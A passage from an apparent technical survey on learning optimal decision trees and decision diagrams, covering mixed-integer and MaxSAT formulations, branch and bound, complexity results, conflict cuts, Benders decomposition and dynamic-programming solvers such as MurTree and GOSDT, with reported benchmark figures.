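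Below the skeleton there is one terminal node for each class. A branch may lead to any node in the next layer or straight to a class, so easy cases can leave early and the remaining layers can deal with the harder ones. Records go left at a node if their weighted sum of features is below the node's threshold and right otherwise. The main variables are:

- d(u) is 1 if the diagram uses node u.
- yᴸ(u→v) is 1 if the left branch of u leads to v, and yᴿ(u→v) is 1 if the right branch does.
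- wᴸᵢ(u) and wᴿᵢ(u) are the amounts of record i's flow that turn left and right at u.
- zᴸᵢ(u→v) and zᴿᵢ(u→v) are the amounts that then travel from u to v.

In FlowOCT, only correctly classified records send any flow. Here every record sends one unit from the root, and the objective counts the units that arrive at the wrong class. Whatever enters a node must leave it:

wᴸᵢ(v) + wᴿᵢ(v) = total flow of record i into v,

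wᴸᵢ(u) = Σ zᴸᵢ(u→v), and likewise for the right.

The arc variables determine the shape of the diagram. A node in use has exactly one destination on each side:

Σ yᴸ(u→v) = Σ yᴿ(u→v) = d(u).

A node other than the root can be in use only if some branch leads to it, and a branch can lead only to a node in use. The two branches of a node cannot lead to the same place, because such a split would be pointless:

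d(v) ≤ Σ (yᴸ(u→v) + yᴿ(u→v)), summed over the nodes u above v,

yᴸ(u→v) + yᴿ(u→v) ≤ d(v).

Finally, flow can use only the arcs that exist, so zᴸᵢ(u→v) ≤ yᴸ(u→v), and the same holds on the right. Branches can merge because none of these constraints limits a node to one incoming branch. To train trees with the same program, Florio and colleagues fix the arcs in the shape of a tree beforehand.

The split constraints are if-then conditions. With x for the features of record i, a for the weights at node v and b for its threshold,

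if wᴸᵢ(v) = 1, then a·x + ε ≤ b,

if wᴿᵢ(v) = 1, then a·x ≥ b.

The small constant ε is 0.0001, and the weights lie between −1 and 1. Splits are therefore diagonal unless the developer restricts each node to one feature. To do this, the developer adds a yes-or-no variable for every node and feature, requires exactly one per node to be 1, and forces the other features' weights to 0. For the 57 features of Spambase and a skeleton of 15 nodes, this adds 855 whole-number variables to the program.

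### Counting the whole-number variables

The flow constraints alone do not stop a record from sending half its unit left and half right. Florio and colleagues prevent this with a yes-or-no variable sᵢ(l) for every record and every layer, which is 1 if the record turns right in layer l:

Σ wᴸᵢ(u) ≤ 1 − sᵢ(l) and Σ wᴿᵢ(u) ≤ sᵢ(l), summed over the nodes u in layer l.

The proof that this is enough goes layer by layer. A whole unit enters the root, and s determines which branch it takes. That branch has a single destination, so the whole unit arrives at one node in the next layer or at a class. The same argument then applies to that node.

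Each record therefore needs one integer variable per layer. A tree-shaped skeleton with |V| nodes has about log₂ |V| layers, so n records need on the order of n log |V| such variables. Bertsimas and Dunn's OCT has one for every pair of record and leaf, or on the order of n|V|. For 1,000 records and a tree of depth 4, the decision diagram needs 4,000 of these variables, compared with 16,000 for OCT. The diagram also has arc variables, but their number does not depend on the number of records.

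The saving is smaller for narrow diagrams. The skeletons 1-2-2-2-2-2-2-2 and 1-2-4-8 both have 15 splits, but the first has eight layers and the second has four, so the first needs twice as many of these variables. FlowOCT and BinOCT, whose variable counts do not grow with the number of records, do better still by this measure.

### Mirror images, the objective and a weak bound

Reversing the inequality at a node and swapping its two branches produces an equivalent diagram. A diagram with 15 splits therefore has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 such versions, and a solver could waste a lot of time ruling them out. Florio and colleagues number the nodes and require the left branch of every node to lead to a lower number than the right branch. From the third layer down, they also order the nodes within a layer by how many branches lead into them. These symmetry-breaking constraints remove duplicates without removing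 any classifier.

The objective to minimise is

(share of training records misclassified) + α × (nodes in use, not counting the root) / (nodes in the skeleton, not counting the root).

With 15 nodes in the skeleton, every split after the first has to reduce training error by at least 0.7 percentage points when α = 0.1, and by at least 7.1 points when α = 1.

The split conditions bring back the weakness of OCT's relaxation, because solvers turn them into big-M constraints such as

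a·x + ε ≤ b + M(1 − wᴸᵢ(v)).

In the relaxation, the root's weights and threshold can all be 0. The constraint then becomes ε ≤ M(1 − wᴸᵢ(v)), so all but a tiny fraction of a record's unit can go left. The matching constraint allows any record's whole unit to go right. If left leads to "negative" and right to "positive", almost all of each record's unit in a two-class data set can reach the record's own class. The solver therefore starts with a bound of practically zero errors, whatever the data.

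### How often the solver finished

Training has two steps. First, a heuristic works down the skeleton and picks, for each node, the one-feature split with the highest information gain (a measure of how much a split reduces the mixture of classes, similar in purpose to Gini impurity). If a layer produces more branches than the next layer has nodes, the heuristic merges the pair that loses the least information when combined. It repeats this construction for 60 seconds, using a random 60 percent of the features at each split, and prunes splits that improve the diagram too little to justify the added complexity. Second, the solver Gurobi searches for a better diagram for up to 600 seconds, and it can discard any part of the search that cannot beat the heuristic's diagram.

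Florio and colleagues tested this on 54 public data sets with between 47 and 6,435 records, the same ones Bertsimas and Dunn had used. They used half of each data set for training, a quarter for choosing the settings and a quarter for testing, and repeated everything with five random divisions. With five penalties, two kinds of split, four diagram skeletons and one tree skeleton, this made 13,500 runs in total.

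Gurobi proved optimality in 4,356 runs, or 32 percent. In another 25 percent it improved on the heuristic without a proof, and in the remaining 43 percent it did neither. Allowing branches to merge made almost no difference to the proof rate, which was 32 percent for diagrams and 33 percent for trees. The penalty mattered more. Gurobi proved optimality in 42 percent of runs at α = 1, where the best model is often tiny, but in only 28 percent at α = 0.01, the penalty that tuning selected most often. At that setting, Gurobi neither improved on the heuristic's solution nor proved it optimal in 65 percent of runs, so many of the "optimal" diagrams in the comparison may be the heuristic's solutions.

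Van Dijk later ran the same program for 20 minutes per data set on a laptop, with one-feature splits and no size penalty. It reached a proven optimum on eight of 57 data sets, the largest of which had 215 records, and failed to improve on the heuristic for the other 49. All eight optimal diagrams classified every training record correctly, which made their optimality trivial to prove, because no model can make fewer than zero errors and the solver's lower bound starts near zero. The solver never proved that a diagram with some training errors was optimal.

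More computing time can change this. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, used an adapted version of the program on samples of 500 records from three data sets about income, credit card default and reoffending. Their skeleton, 1-2-3-3-3, allowed up to 12 splits. They gave each run up to an hour on 16 processor threads and restarted the unfinished ones from solutions to stricter versions of the same problem. All runs converged within five rounds. The data probably made this easier too, since at least two of the three sets contain only yes-or-no features, so many records are likely to have the same feature values.

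### Accuracy and minimum flow

On test data from all 54 data sets, diagrams with diagonal splits averaged 80.9 percent accuracy and trees with diagonal splits averaged 79.9 percent. A paired statistical test suggests this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With one-feature splits, diagrams averaged 79.9 percent and trees 79.5 percent, a difference too small to tell which is more accurate.

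Florio and colleagues base their main comparison on 18 of these data sets, on which they say they could consistently find optimal trees and diagrams. The selection rule in their appendix is looser and requires only that the solver beat the heuristic in at least half of the runs and that the best model have at least as many splits as there are classes. On these 18, diagrams with diagonal splits had an advantage of 1.9 percentage points, while one-feature diagrams and trees were again about equal.

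Part of the advantage may come from tuning. Florio and colleagues could choose among 20 settings for diagrams (four skeletons times five penalties) but only five for trees (the penalties alone). On Monks1 and Monks3, which have two classes each, all the trees and diagrams scored between 40 and 48 percent, worse than tossing a coin, which suggests a fault in how the data were prepared or divided. These two data sets contribute about a fifth of the one-point average gain for diagonal diagrams.

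The program can also limit fragmentation directly, by requiring every node in use to receive at least a set share of the training records. Raising this minimum from 5 to 20 percent lowered test accuracy from 82.8 to 82.3 percent with diagonal splits and from 84.0 to 83.5 percent with one-feature splits. Half a point seems a small loss for avoiding splits that rest on a handful of cases. At 20 percent, no layer can have more than five nodes, because each record passes through at most one node per layer. This excludes a full tree of depth 4, which has eight splits in its bottom row, but still allows a long diagram two nodes wide. Florio and colleagues call the requirement a stability constraint, but they measured only its effect on accuracy, not whether training on slightly different records produces a similar diagram.

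### Learning diagrams with MaxSAT

*Optimizing Binary Decision Diagrams with MaxSAT for Classification* (Hu, Huguet and Siala, 2022) replaces the mixed-integer program with MaxSAT, in which a solver must make all the "hard" true-or-false statements true and as many of the "soft" ones as possible. Here the hard statements describe the diagram, and the soft ones state that each record is classified correctly. The diagrams are ordered, meaning every path tests features in the same order and none of them twice. To build a diagram of depth H, the solver only has to choose H yes-or-no features and fill in a truth table with 2ᴴ entries. The smallest ordered diagram for that table then follows automatically.

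Hu and colleagues compared these diagrams with MaxSAT trees on 15 data sets, with 15 minutes of solving time. The diagrams were smaller throughout, and accuracy was usually close. But the node counts include leaves, and a two-class diagram never needs more than two leaves. At depth 2, a typical diagram has four nodes, two of which are splits, while a typical tree has seven nodes, three of which are splits.

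The fixed order can also lower accuracy. On the chess data set kr-vs-kp, trees of depth 2 reached 87 percent test accuracy and diagrams 77 percent, since a tree can use a different second split in each branch. On the Cleveland heart data, however, diagrams of depth 3 reached 83 percent and trees 77 percent.

At depth 2, the solver proved its diagram optimal on all but one data set. Deeper diagrams were harder to optimize. On the gene-sequence data set splice-1, training accuracy fell from 88 percent at depth 4 to 63 percent at depth 6. The solver must have run out of time far from the optimum, because a depth-6 diagram can match the depth-4 one by leaving the two extra features unused.

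In *SAT-Based Learning of Compact Binary Decision Diagrams for Classification*, Shati, Cohen and McIlraith (2023) extended the approach to numerical features and more than two classes. They also made diagram size a second objective, and report that this produced more compact diagrams without a loss of accuracy. According to van Dijk, their largest data set had fewer than 2,000 records. *Cost-Optimal Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation* (2026) addresses the related problem of evaluating an already known rule as efficiently as possible.

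### Giving up the proof

Van Dijk's own method, DDLS, is a local search, so it does not prove that the final diagram is optimal. It starts from a diagram built with information gain, then repeatedly changes one split or redirects one branch, keeping any change that does not make the objective worse. On the eight data sets that the mixed-integer program had solved, DDLS matched its perfect training accuracy on seven and reached 99.9 percent on the other. In a separate test with tuned settings, each DDLS run took less than a second, whereas the mixed-integer program needed several minutes on four of the eight.

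Local search can handle larger data sets, so it also allows a broader test of merging. Van Dijk ran the same search on 57 data sets with and without allowing branches to merge, and compared both versions with IAI, a local-search tree method that DDLS is modelled on. All three used one-feature splits.

| Average over 57 data sets | DDLS diagrams | DDLS restricted to trees | IAI trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
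| Test accuracy | 83.7% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| Number of splits | 12.5 | 10.9 | 10.2 |
| Depth | 5.6 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Questions asked per record | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Share of training records reaching an average split | 46.3% | 44.6% | 56.2% |

Merging brought a small gain in accuracy, but the diagrams were larger and deeper than the trees, the opposite of what the odd-or-even rule suggests. IAI's trees were also the least fragmented, because they were so small. Diagrams were less fragmented only when compared with trees of similar size. A diagram with 40 splits had about the same average share of records per split as a tree with 25. There is therefore little evidence that merging helps someone who wants a short model to read. It looks more useful where a problem needs several dozen splits.

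The search must still find the right merges. Van Dijk generated 480 artificial data sets from known diagrams, which DDLS could have reproduced exactly. On most of them, DDLS did worse than tree methods. Its training accuracy was also low, so the problem was not overfitting. Running the search 50 times from the same starting diagram and keeping the best result brought DDLS close to IAI in many cases.

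## How a solver proves a tree optimal, and how long it takes

To prove a tree optimal, a solver has to rule out every other tree the program allows, and there are too many to check one by one. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are a million ways to choose the three splits of a full depth-2 tree and 10³⁰ ways to choose the 15 splits of a full depth-4 tree. Solvers therefore use branch and bound, a method from 1960 that can discard huge groups of trees at once.

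### Branch and bound

The solver starts with the relaxation, whose best value no real tree can exceed. Suppose the solver already has a tree that classifies 80 of 100 training records correctly, and the relaxation's best value is 95. The optimality gap is then (95 − 80) / 95, or about 16 percent.

If the relaxation's solution consists of whole numbers, it is a real tree and the search is over. Usually some variables are fractional. For example, the variable for "the root splits on age" might be 0.5. The solver then branches on this variable by creating two smaller problems, one in which the root must split on age and one in which it must not. Every tree belongs to exactly one of them.

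Next, the solver solves the relaxation of each smaller problem. If the best value with age at the root is 78, the solver can discard every tree in that group without checking them individually, because it already has a tree that gets 80 right. If the best value without age at the root is 91, that group may still contain a better tree, so the solver picks another fractional variable and branches again. The bound for the whole problem is now 91.

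The solver closes the gap by finding better trees and by branching further, which lowers the bounds of the remaining branches. Whenever a relaxation has a whole-number solution, that solution is a new tree. If the tree classifies 84 records correctly, the solver can discard every branch with a bound of 84 or less. Once no remaining branch could contain a better tree, the gap is zero and the solver has its certificate of optimality.

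A certificate of optimality is valid only if the search behind it covers every allowed tree. In *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundation*, He (2025) ran two specialised algorithms that their developers claimed would solve the same problem exactly, but they returned trees with significantly different objective values on the same data. He suspects that one of them does not search all the trees. A mixed-integer program reduces this risk because the developer has to write down exactly which trees are allowed, and a widely used solver does the searching.

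### Why no method is fast on every data set

In the worst case, branch and bound discards almost nothing, and there is good reason to think that no other method can always avoid this. Papers on optimal trees usually cite *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* (Hyafil and Rivest, 1976) on this point. A method that solved every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which decades of effort have found none.

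But Hyafil and Rivest studied a slightly different problem from training a classifier. Given a set of items and a set of yes-or-no tests, the goal is to find the tree that identifies every item with the fewest tests on average, as Adler and Heeringa (2005) explain in *Approximating Optimal Decision Trees*. A classifier only has to separate the classes, so many records can share a leaf.

Training a classifier is hard too. Irmai, Stein and Andres (2024) prove this for yes-or-no features in their lecture notes, *Machine Learning I*. Gahlawat and Zehavi (2025), in *Learning Small Decision Trees with Few Outliers*, describe the construction used in another proof, by Ordyniak and Szeider.

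Choosing the smallest group of people that includes a member of every committee is a well-known NP-hard problem, and it can be restated as finding the smallest decision tree that makes no errors. Each person becomes a feature, and each committee becomes a negative record in which only its members' features are true. There is also one positive record, in which every feature is false. In a tree without errors, each negative record must separate from the positive record at some split, and that split must test a member of its committee, because the two records differ only in those features. The people tested along the positive record's path therefore include a member of every committee. Conversely, testing any such group of k people one after another gives an error-free tree with k splits. So a fast method for finding the smallest error-free tree would also find the smallest group.

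For identifying items, Adler and Heeringa prove that the greedy method of always choosing the most even split gives a tree whose average number of tests is at most ln(n) + 1 times the minimum for n items, or about eight times for 1,000 items. For finding the smallest tree that fits a set of labels, they cite results that make such a guarantee very unlikely for any efficient method. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) shows that finding a tree within any constant factor of the smallest size is NP-hard even when the tree may make a few errors and the learner can query the label of any case.

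These results are less discouraging for trees that people can read, because those trees have a small, fixed depth. For a fixed depth, the number of trees grows only polynomially with the number of features, although the exponent roughly doubles with each level. Researchers in parameterised complexity ask whether an algorithm can avoid this, so that greater depth multiplies the running time without raising the exponent. According to Gahlawat and Zehavi, this is almost certainly impossible in general, but possible if any two records from different classes differ in only a few features. They prove that allowing errors makes the problem hard again, unless the number of errors is also small.

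Real data seldom meet these conditions. A tree with 80 percent accuracy on 1,000 records makes 200 errors, and after binarisation two records may differ in hundreds of columns. For numerical features, *The Influence of Dimensions on the Complexity of Computing Decision Trees* (2022) shows that the exponent must also depend on the number of features. Even improving an existing tree is hard, since Harviainen, Sommer and Sorge (2025) show in *Improving Decision Trees through the Lens of Parameterized Local Search* that finding the best way to change a given number of its thresholds is NP-complete in general.

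### Two records that mislead the relaxation

Hardness results describe worst cases, but bounds can be weak even on very simple data. Suppose two records have identical features, with feature 1 false and feature 2 true, but opposite labels. This is common in practice, as when two patients have the same recorded symptoms but only one has the disease. Every tree sends both records to the same leaf, so it classifies exactly one correctly.

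The relaxation of FlowOCT, the formulation that treats correctly classified records as flow, counts both records as correct even for a tree of depth 1. It splits the root half on feature 1 and half on feature 2. Each record has one true feature and one false one, so it can send half a unit of flow left and half a unit right. Each leaf gives half of its prediction to each class, so it lets through half a unit from each record, and the two leaves together let through a full unit per record. The bound is 2, but the best tree classifies only 1 record correctly, a gap of 50 percent.

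Here, branching solves the problem quickly. If the root must split on feature 1, both records go to the left leaf, which makes a single prediction. Because the records belong to different classes, at most one is classified correctly. If the root must split on feature 2, both records go right, with the same result. Both branches therefore have a bound of 1, and the search ends.

The proof takes longer with more features. Suppose the records share 20 features, ten of them false and ten true. When the solver forbids a split on one feature, the relaxation can move the weight to another feature with the same value and keep its bound of 2. A solver that branches only on features must forbid splits on at least ten of them before the bound can fall. Branching on a leaf's class would be much faster here because it lowers the bound to 1.5, and since the number of correct records must be whole, at most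 one can be correct. But a real data set may contain hundreds of such pairs, and the solver cannot determine in advance which variable is best to branch on.

Tu and colleagues repair the relaxation directly. Let g1 and g2 be 1 if the tree classifies the respective record correctly and 0 otherwise. They add the constraint

g1 + g2 ≤ 1.

Every real tree satisfies this constraint, so adding it excludes none of them. It does exclude the half-and-half solution, which lowers the bound to 1 before any branching. Constraints that remove only fractional solutions are called cuts, and this one is a conflict cut. The same kind of cut works for larger groups. If 30 sick and 5 healthy patients have identical features, no tree can classify more than 30 of the 35 correctly.

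Exact conflicts are rare in many data sets, so Tu and colleagues also use near conflicts. If two records of opposite classes differ only in feature 4, then

g3 + g4 ≤ 1 + (number of splits on feature 4).

If two records have different labels and differ only in feature 4, a tree that never tests feature 4 can classify only one of them correctly. Cuts add this kind of limit to the relaxation. In experiments, the relaxation typically counted almost every record as correct while giving most features no weight, and the cuts rule out that combination. There are too many cuts to list in advance, so during the search the solver groups the records that agree on all the features the current relaxation uses and adds any cut that a group violates.

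### Checking one tree at a time

Weak bounds slow the solver, and so does solving each relaxation, because FlowOCT has many flow variables. Aghaei and colleagues remove these variables with Benders decomposition, a 1962 technique that divides a large program into a main problem and many easy subproblems.

In the main problem, the solver chooses the splits and the leaf classes. The problem has only one variable per record, g, which is 1 if the record counts as correct. At first, nothing connects these variables to the tree, so the solver can propose any tree and count all eight records as correct. The algorithm then sends each record down the proposed tree. If a record counted as correct reaches a leaf with the wrong class, the algorithm adds a constraint to the main problem and the solver tries again.

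Suppose the solver proposes the greedy tree, with C at the root and A at nodes 2 and 3, and node 5 predicts "negative". Record 2 is positive, with A true and B and C false. It goes left at the root and right at node 2, and so ends up in node 5. If all three upper nodes must split, the new constraint is

g(2) ≤ b(1, A) + b(2, B) + b(2, C) + w(5, positive).

As before, b encodes which feature a node splits on and w which class a leaf predicts. Record 2 can now count as correct only if the root splits on A, node 2 splits on B or C, or node 5 predicts "positive". Any of these changes would either send the record somewhere else or correct its leaf. The constraint also applies to every other tree that sends record 2 along the same path for the same reasons, whatever happens at node 3.

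Checking a record takes no more steps than the tree has levels. Aghaei and colleagues prove that the constraints found this way cannot be tightened, whereas a general-purpose method may produce weaker ones and need more rounds. They call their method BendersOCT.

### Why distinct records matter more than the total

BendersOCT still has one variable for each record, so it too benefits from merging duplicates into weighted records. After merging, 10,000 copies need only one variable and one check. Tu and colleagues counted the distinct records in 50 data sets after binarisation, including these:

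| Data set | Yes-or-no features | Records | Distinct records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis | 14 | 110,204 | 140 |
| COMPAS | 12 | 6,907 | 213 |
| Skin | 80 | 245,057 | 5,466 |
| Pendigits | 216 | 7,494 | 7,415 |
| Adult | 81 | 32,561 | 23,874 |

Skin has more than 30 times as many records as Pendigits, but fewer after merging. If a hospital collected another 100,000 cases for data like the sepsis records, the program would hardly grow, because most of them would only change the weights.

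Running times partly support this. When Tu and colleagues maximised the F1-score at depth 5, the solver finished the COMPAS data in less than a second. On a diabetes data set with only 768 records, all of them distinct, it had a gap of 65 percent after 15 minutes. But the diabetes data also have 112 features, compared with 12 for COMPAS, so duplicates cannot be the whole explanation. A heart data set with just 270 records and 381 features had a gap of 38 percent.

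Using fewer features creates more duplicates. Without C, the eight records reduce to four distinct ones instead of six. With ten yes-or-no features and two classes, there are at most 2,048 distinct records, however large the data set is. Tu and Fan (2026), in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, therefore choose a short list of candidate features and merge the records again each time the list changes. On five data sets, merging made a solver based on dynamic programming up to 121 times faster. As with a list of thresholds, the proof of optimality then covers only trees built from the listed features.

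### How often solvers finish

Aghaei and colleagues tested BendersOCT on 12 data sets with at most 3,196 records. Five random divisions of each data set and depths from 2 to 5 gave 240 problems without a size penalty. Given an hour per problem, OCT and BinOCT each proved 122 trees optimal. BendersOCT reached the same number within 116 seconds, from which Aghaei and colleagues calculate a 31-fold speedup. With the full hour, it proved 143, raising the share of solved problems from 51 to 60 percent. Such a small gain from a much faster method is what one would expect if difficulty grows exponentially.

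Tu and colleagues used 50 data sets of 47 to 245,057 records, the same four depths and a limit of 900 seconds. Without a starting tree, their method solved 140 problems with merging and cuts, probably out of 200 (50 data sets at four depths), and 129 with merging alone. The full version solved 118 in less than 45 seconds, apparently as many as BendersOCT solved in 900.

A good starting tree also helps, because the solver can discard more branches of its search from the outset. This tree usually comes from CART, but Tu and colleagues build it by solving a series of smaller problems. They first find the best depth-2 tree that uses only the features CART used and a few others that rank as important in a random forest (a large ensemble of trees). That tree is the starting point for the full depth-2 problem. The solution to the full problem then helps build a starting tree for depth 3, and so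 on. Alston and colleagues also use smaller trees as starting points for larger ones.

The next table gives averages over the 50 data sets after 900 seconds. Lower objective values are better.

| Depth | Final gap, CART start | Final gap, improved start | Final objective, CART start | Final objective, improved start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 18.3% | 4.0% | 0.245 | 0.229 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 13.8% | 0.215 | 0.203 |
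| 4 | 33.3% | 22.3% | 0.211 | 0.199 |
| 5 | 35.6% | 26.3% | 0.202 | 0.195 |

The solver usually comes close to proving its tree optimal at depth 2, but a typical run at depth 5 is far from a proof, even with the improved start. For a data set with exactly the average values, the solver would have a tree with an objective of 0.195 and would not have ruled out a tree with an objective as low as 0.144.

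The improved starting trees for depth 5 already had an average objective of 0.199, so the final run improved it by only 0.004. But preparing these trees takes several solver runs, and unless the 900 seconds include that work, some of the advantage over CART comes from extra computing time.

### A relaxation with no gap

*An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees* (Tu and Fan, September 2026) presents a program whose relaxation is exact for trees of any fixed depth with yes-or-no features. The relaxation's best value always equals that of the best real tree, so the solver does not need to branch.

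FlowOCT has separate variables for each split and each leaf, and the relaxation can mix them in ways that don't correspond to any tree. Tu and Fan instead use one variable for each combination of decisions. At depth 3, the program has four groups of nodes, each containing two neighbouring leaves and the three nodes above them. Each variable stands for one way of filling in all five positions. Further constraints ensure the groups agree on the nodes they share.

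For the two conflicting records and a tree of depth 1, there is one group, and each variable stands for a complete tree. The relaxation can still mix half of one tree with half of another, but each tree classifies one record correctly, so any mixture also gets one right on average, and the bound is 1.

The drawback is the number of combinations, which with 100 features and two classes is about 16 million at depth 3 and 3.2 billion at depth 4 before any simplification. Tu and Fan reduce the program by merging combinations that have the same effect on the rest of the tree. They also have two ways to avoid solving it all at once. One starts with a few combinations and adds promising ones until a bound over all trees proves the result optimal. The other solves subtrees separately and combines the results, much as dynamic programming does.

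The exact program proved optimality on some problems where a mixed-integer program ran out of time. The two other methods were typically about ten times faster than a leading exact method. The number of variables does not grow with the number of records, but a rule that connects different branches, such as a limit on the total number of splits, requires a larger program.

### What a run stopped early provides

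If the solver runs out of time, it returns the best tree found so far and an upper bound on how many records any tree of the permitted kind could classify correctly. For example, if the tree gets 900 of 1,000 records right and the bound is 950, the tree makes 100 errors and no permitted tree makes fewer than 50. This doesn't prove the tree optimal, but CART gives no such bound.

The gap can be misleading because its size depends on whether it is measured by correct records or by errors. For the same tree and the same bound, it is (950 − 900) / 950, or about 5 percent, by correct records and (100 − 50) / 100, or 50 percent, by errors. Aghaei and colleagues count errors, so their gaps look larger than they would if measured by correct records. Asking for the tree's score and the bound is therefore safer than asking for the gap alone.

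A large gap also does not mean that the tree is bad. For the two conflicting records, the solver's tree was optimal from the start, even while the gap was 50 percent. Aghaei and colleagues compared BendersOCT with a local search that takes seconds but does not prove its tree optimal. On the 143 problems that BendersOCT solved, the local search found an equally good tree in 117. On the 97 that BendersOCT could not solve within an hour, the local search had the better tree in 41, BendersOCT in 35, and they tied in 21. On those 97 problems, someone who only wanted a tree that fits the training data well would have gained little from running BendersOCT for an hour, apart from the bound.

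## Dynamic programming and near-optimal search

Once a tree's root split is fixed, each record goes either left or right, so no choice in the left subtree can change the number of errors in the right one. A computer can therefore find the best subtree for each side separately and add up their errors. If each side has 1,000 possible subtrees, the computer checks 2,000 subtrees instead of a million pairs.

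General-purpose solvers don't treat a tree's left and right subtrees as independent, because the list of variables and constraints they work from doesn't mark them that way. When a solver branches on a choice in the left subtree, it therefore has to deal with the right subtree again in both branches. Specialised algorithms instead use dynamic programming, which solves smaller versions of the problem, stores the answers and combines them. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) describes dynamic programming with branch and bound as the fastest exact approach to decision trees.

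### The recursion

Let V(S, d, m) be the fewest errors that any tree can make on a group of records S, if the tree has depth at most d and at most m splits. Let Leaf(S) be the number of errors that a single leaf makes, which is the number of records outside the group's largest class. If d or m is zero, V(S, d, m) = Leaf(S). Otherwise V(S, d, m) is the smaller of Leaf(S) and

min [ V(S₀, d − 1, m₀) + V(S₁, d − 1, m₁) ],

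where S₀ and S₁ are the records in S for which a feature f is false and true. The minimum runs over all features that actually divide the group, and over all ways to share out the remaining splits, so that m₀ + m₁ = m − 1.

For the eight records, a tree of depth 2 with three splits has two splits left after the root. If the root splits on A, each side can then split on B, which gives zero errors. If the root splits on C, each side has three records of one class and one of the other, and another split on A or B still leaves one error per side. The recursion therefore chooses A (or B, which ties with it), because zero errors is better than two. If the tree is limited to two splits in total, only one side of A can be split again, and the other remains a leaf with two errors.

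The recursion produces the best tree for every number of splits along the way, the same list of trees that Alston and colleagues compute with a mixed-integer program.

### Counting the groups

Different paths can lead to the same group of records. "A is true, then B is false" selects records 1 and 2, and so does "B is false, then A is true". If the algorithm caches its answer for each group, it solves each group only once.

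This also makes it easy to bound the amount of work. A path of length ℓ fixes ℓ features and an answer for each, and the order doesn't matter. With q yes-or-no features and a maximum depth of D, the number of different groups is therefore at most

Σ C(q, ℓ) × 2^ℓ, summed over ℓ from 0 to D,

where C(q, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ features out of q.

| Yes-or-no features | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
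| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 20,001 | 1.3 million | 64 million |
| 500 | 500,001 | 166 million | 41 billion |

With 100 features, the search needs only 64 million groups to find the best of about 10³⁰ full trees of depth 4. Without a cache, the bottom level alone would have 24 times as many entries, because each set of four features would appear once for every order. But the table also shows that having five times as many features multiplies the number of groups by about 126 at depth 3 and 645 at depth 4, which quickly limits this advantage.

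Tu and Fan caution that this is a worst-case count and doesn't predict running time. Many paths lead to empty groups, and an algorithm can use bounds to skip many others, but it may have to solve the same group for several values of d and m.

### DL8.5, MurTree, GOSDT and STreeD

Nijssen and Fromont introduced this kind of search for decision trees in 2007 with the DL8 algorithm. Its 2020 successor, DL8.5, improved the caching and added branch and bound. Suppose DL8.5 already has a tree with 80 errors and is trying a new root split whose left side makes at least 60. The right side is then worth solving only if it could make fewer than 20.

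MurTree, from 2022, is much faster on the last two levels of the tree, where most of the groups are. It finds the best tree of depth 2 without building any trees, by counting how many records in each class have each feature and each pair of features. It then calculates the remaining counts by subtraction. Among the eight records there are four positives: two have A, two have B and none has both. So two positives have only A, two have only B, and none has neither. Of the four negatives, two have both features and two have neither. These counts show that splitting on A and then B leaves four pure leaves.

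Because the two sides are independent, the routine can also choose the second-level splits one at a time. With 100 features, there are a million ways to choose three splits, but the routine makes only 20,000 comparisons because it tries 100 candidates on each side of each of the 100 possible roots. For a tree of depth 4, the main search then goes down only two levels. It reaches at most about 20,000 groups instead of 64 million, and the routine handles everything below them.

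Both MurTree and GOSDT, an algorithm from 2020, also use the result for one group of records to bound the errors in a similar group. Suppose the best subtree of a given depth makes 50 errors on the first group, and a second group lacks six of the first group's records but may contain others. No subtree of the same depth can make fewer than 44 errors on the second group. If one made 43, it would make at most 49 on the first group, even if it got all six missing records wrong, but the minimum there is 50.

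GOSDT minimises the share of training records misclassified plus a penalty λ for each leaf, which is equivalent to a penalty per split because each split adds one leaf. The penalty also provides a simple stopping rule. Splitting a group produces at least two leaves, which contribute at least 2λ to the objective, while a single leaf contributes λ plus its errors as a share of all training records. With 1,000 training records and λ = 0.01, any group in which a leaf would make ten or fewer errors can therefore stay a leaf. Larger penalties make the search faster and the tree smaller.

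A user still has to check that the search finished. The *API reference* for PyMurTree, a Python version of MurTree, lists default limits of 3 for depth and 600 seconds for time. A user who raises the depth limit but not the time limit may get a tree that the algorithm has not proved optimal.

### Objectives that don't split

The recursion works because a tree's total errors are the sum of the errors in its left and right subtrees. STreeD, from 2023, extends it to other separable objectives, meaning those where the best choice for a subtree does not depend on choices elsewhere in the tree. According to Tu and Fan, it can handle unequal penalties for different mistakes, treatment choice, the F1-score and some measures of fairness between groups.

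Dynamic programming can also optimize the F1-score, even though it is a ratio that depends on the whole tree. The score depends only on the numbers of false positives and false negatives, so the algorithm can keep several candidate subtrees for each group. A subtree with three false positives and five false negatives is always better than one with four and five. But if one subtree has three and five and another has five and three, neither is always better, so the algorithm has to keep both until it has combined them with the rest of the tree, which makes the list of candidates for each group longer.

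Requirements that link separate subtrees are harder to handle with dynamic programming. Suppose a clinic wants a tree that uses at most three different blood tests. Whether the left subtree may use a new test depends on which tests the right subtree uses. A mixed-integer program can express this limit with one variable per test and a few constraints, but a dynamic programming algorithm would have to solve each subproblem again for every permitted set of tests. Mixed-integer programming is slower, but it remains useful for conditions that apply to the whole tree.

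### The cost of binarisation

DL8.5, MurTree, GOSDT and STreeD all need yes-or-no features, so a developer must choose between a full list of thresholds and a shorter one, as with FlowOCT. Tu and Fan measured the effect of a longer list by dividing each numerical feature into more and more intervals. They used five data sets, a version of STreeD that merges duplicate records, and a time limit of 600 seconds.

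| Most intervals per numerical feature | Average yes-or-no features | Median time at depth 4 | Average training accuracy, depths 2–4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 101 | 8 seconds | 79.3% |
| 10 | 139 | 59 seconds | 79.5% |
| 20 | 202 | 445 seconds | 79.6% |
| 50 | 344 | time limit | 79.7% |
| 100 | 512 | time limit | 79.7% |

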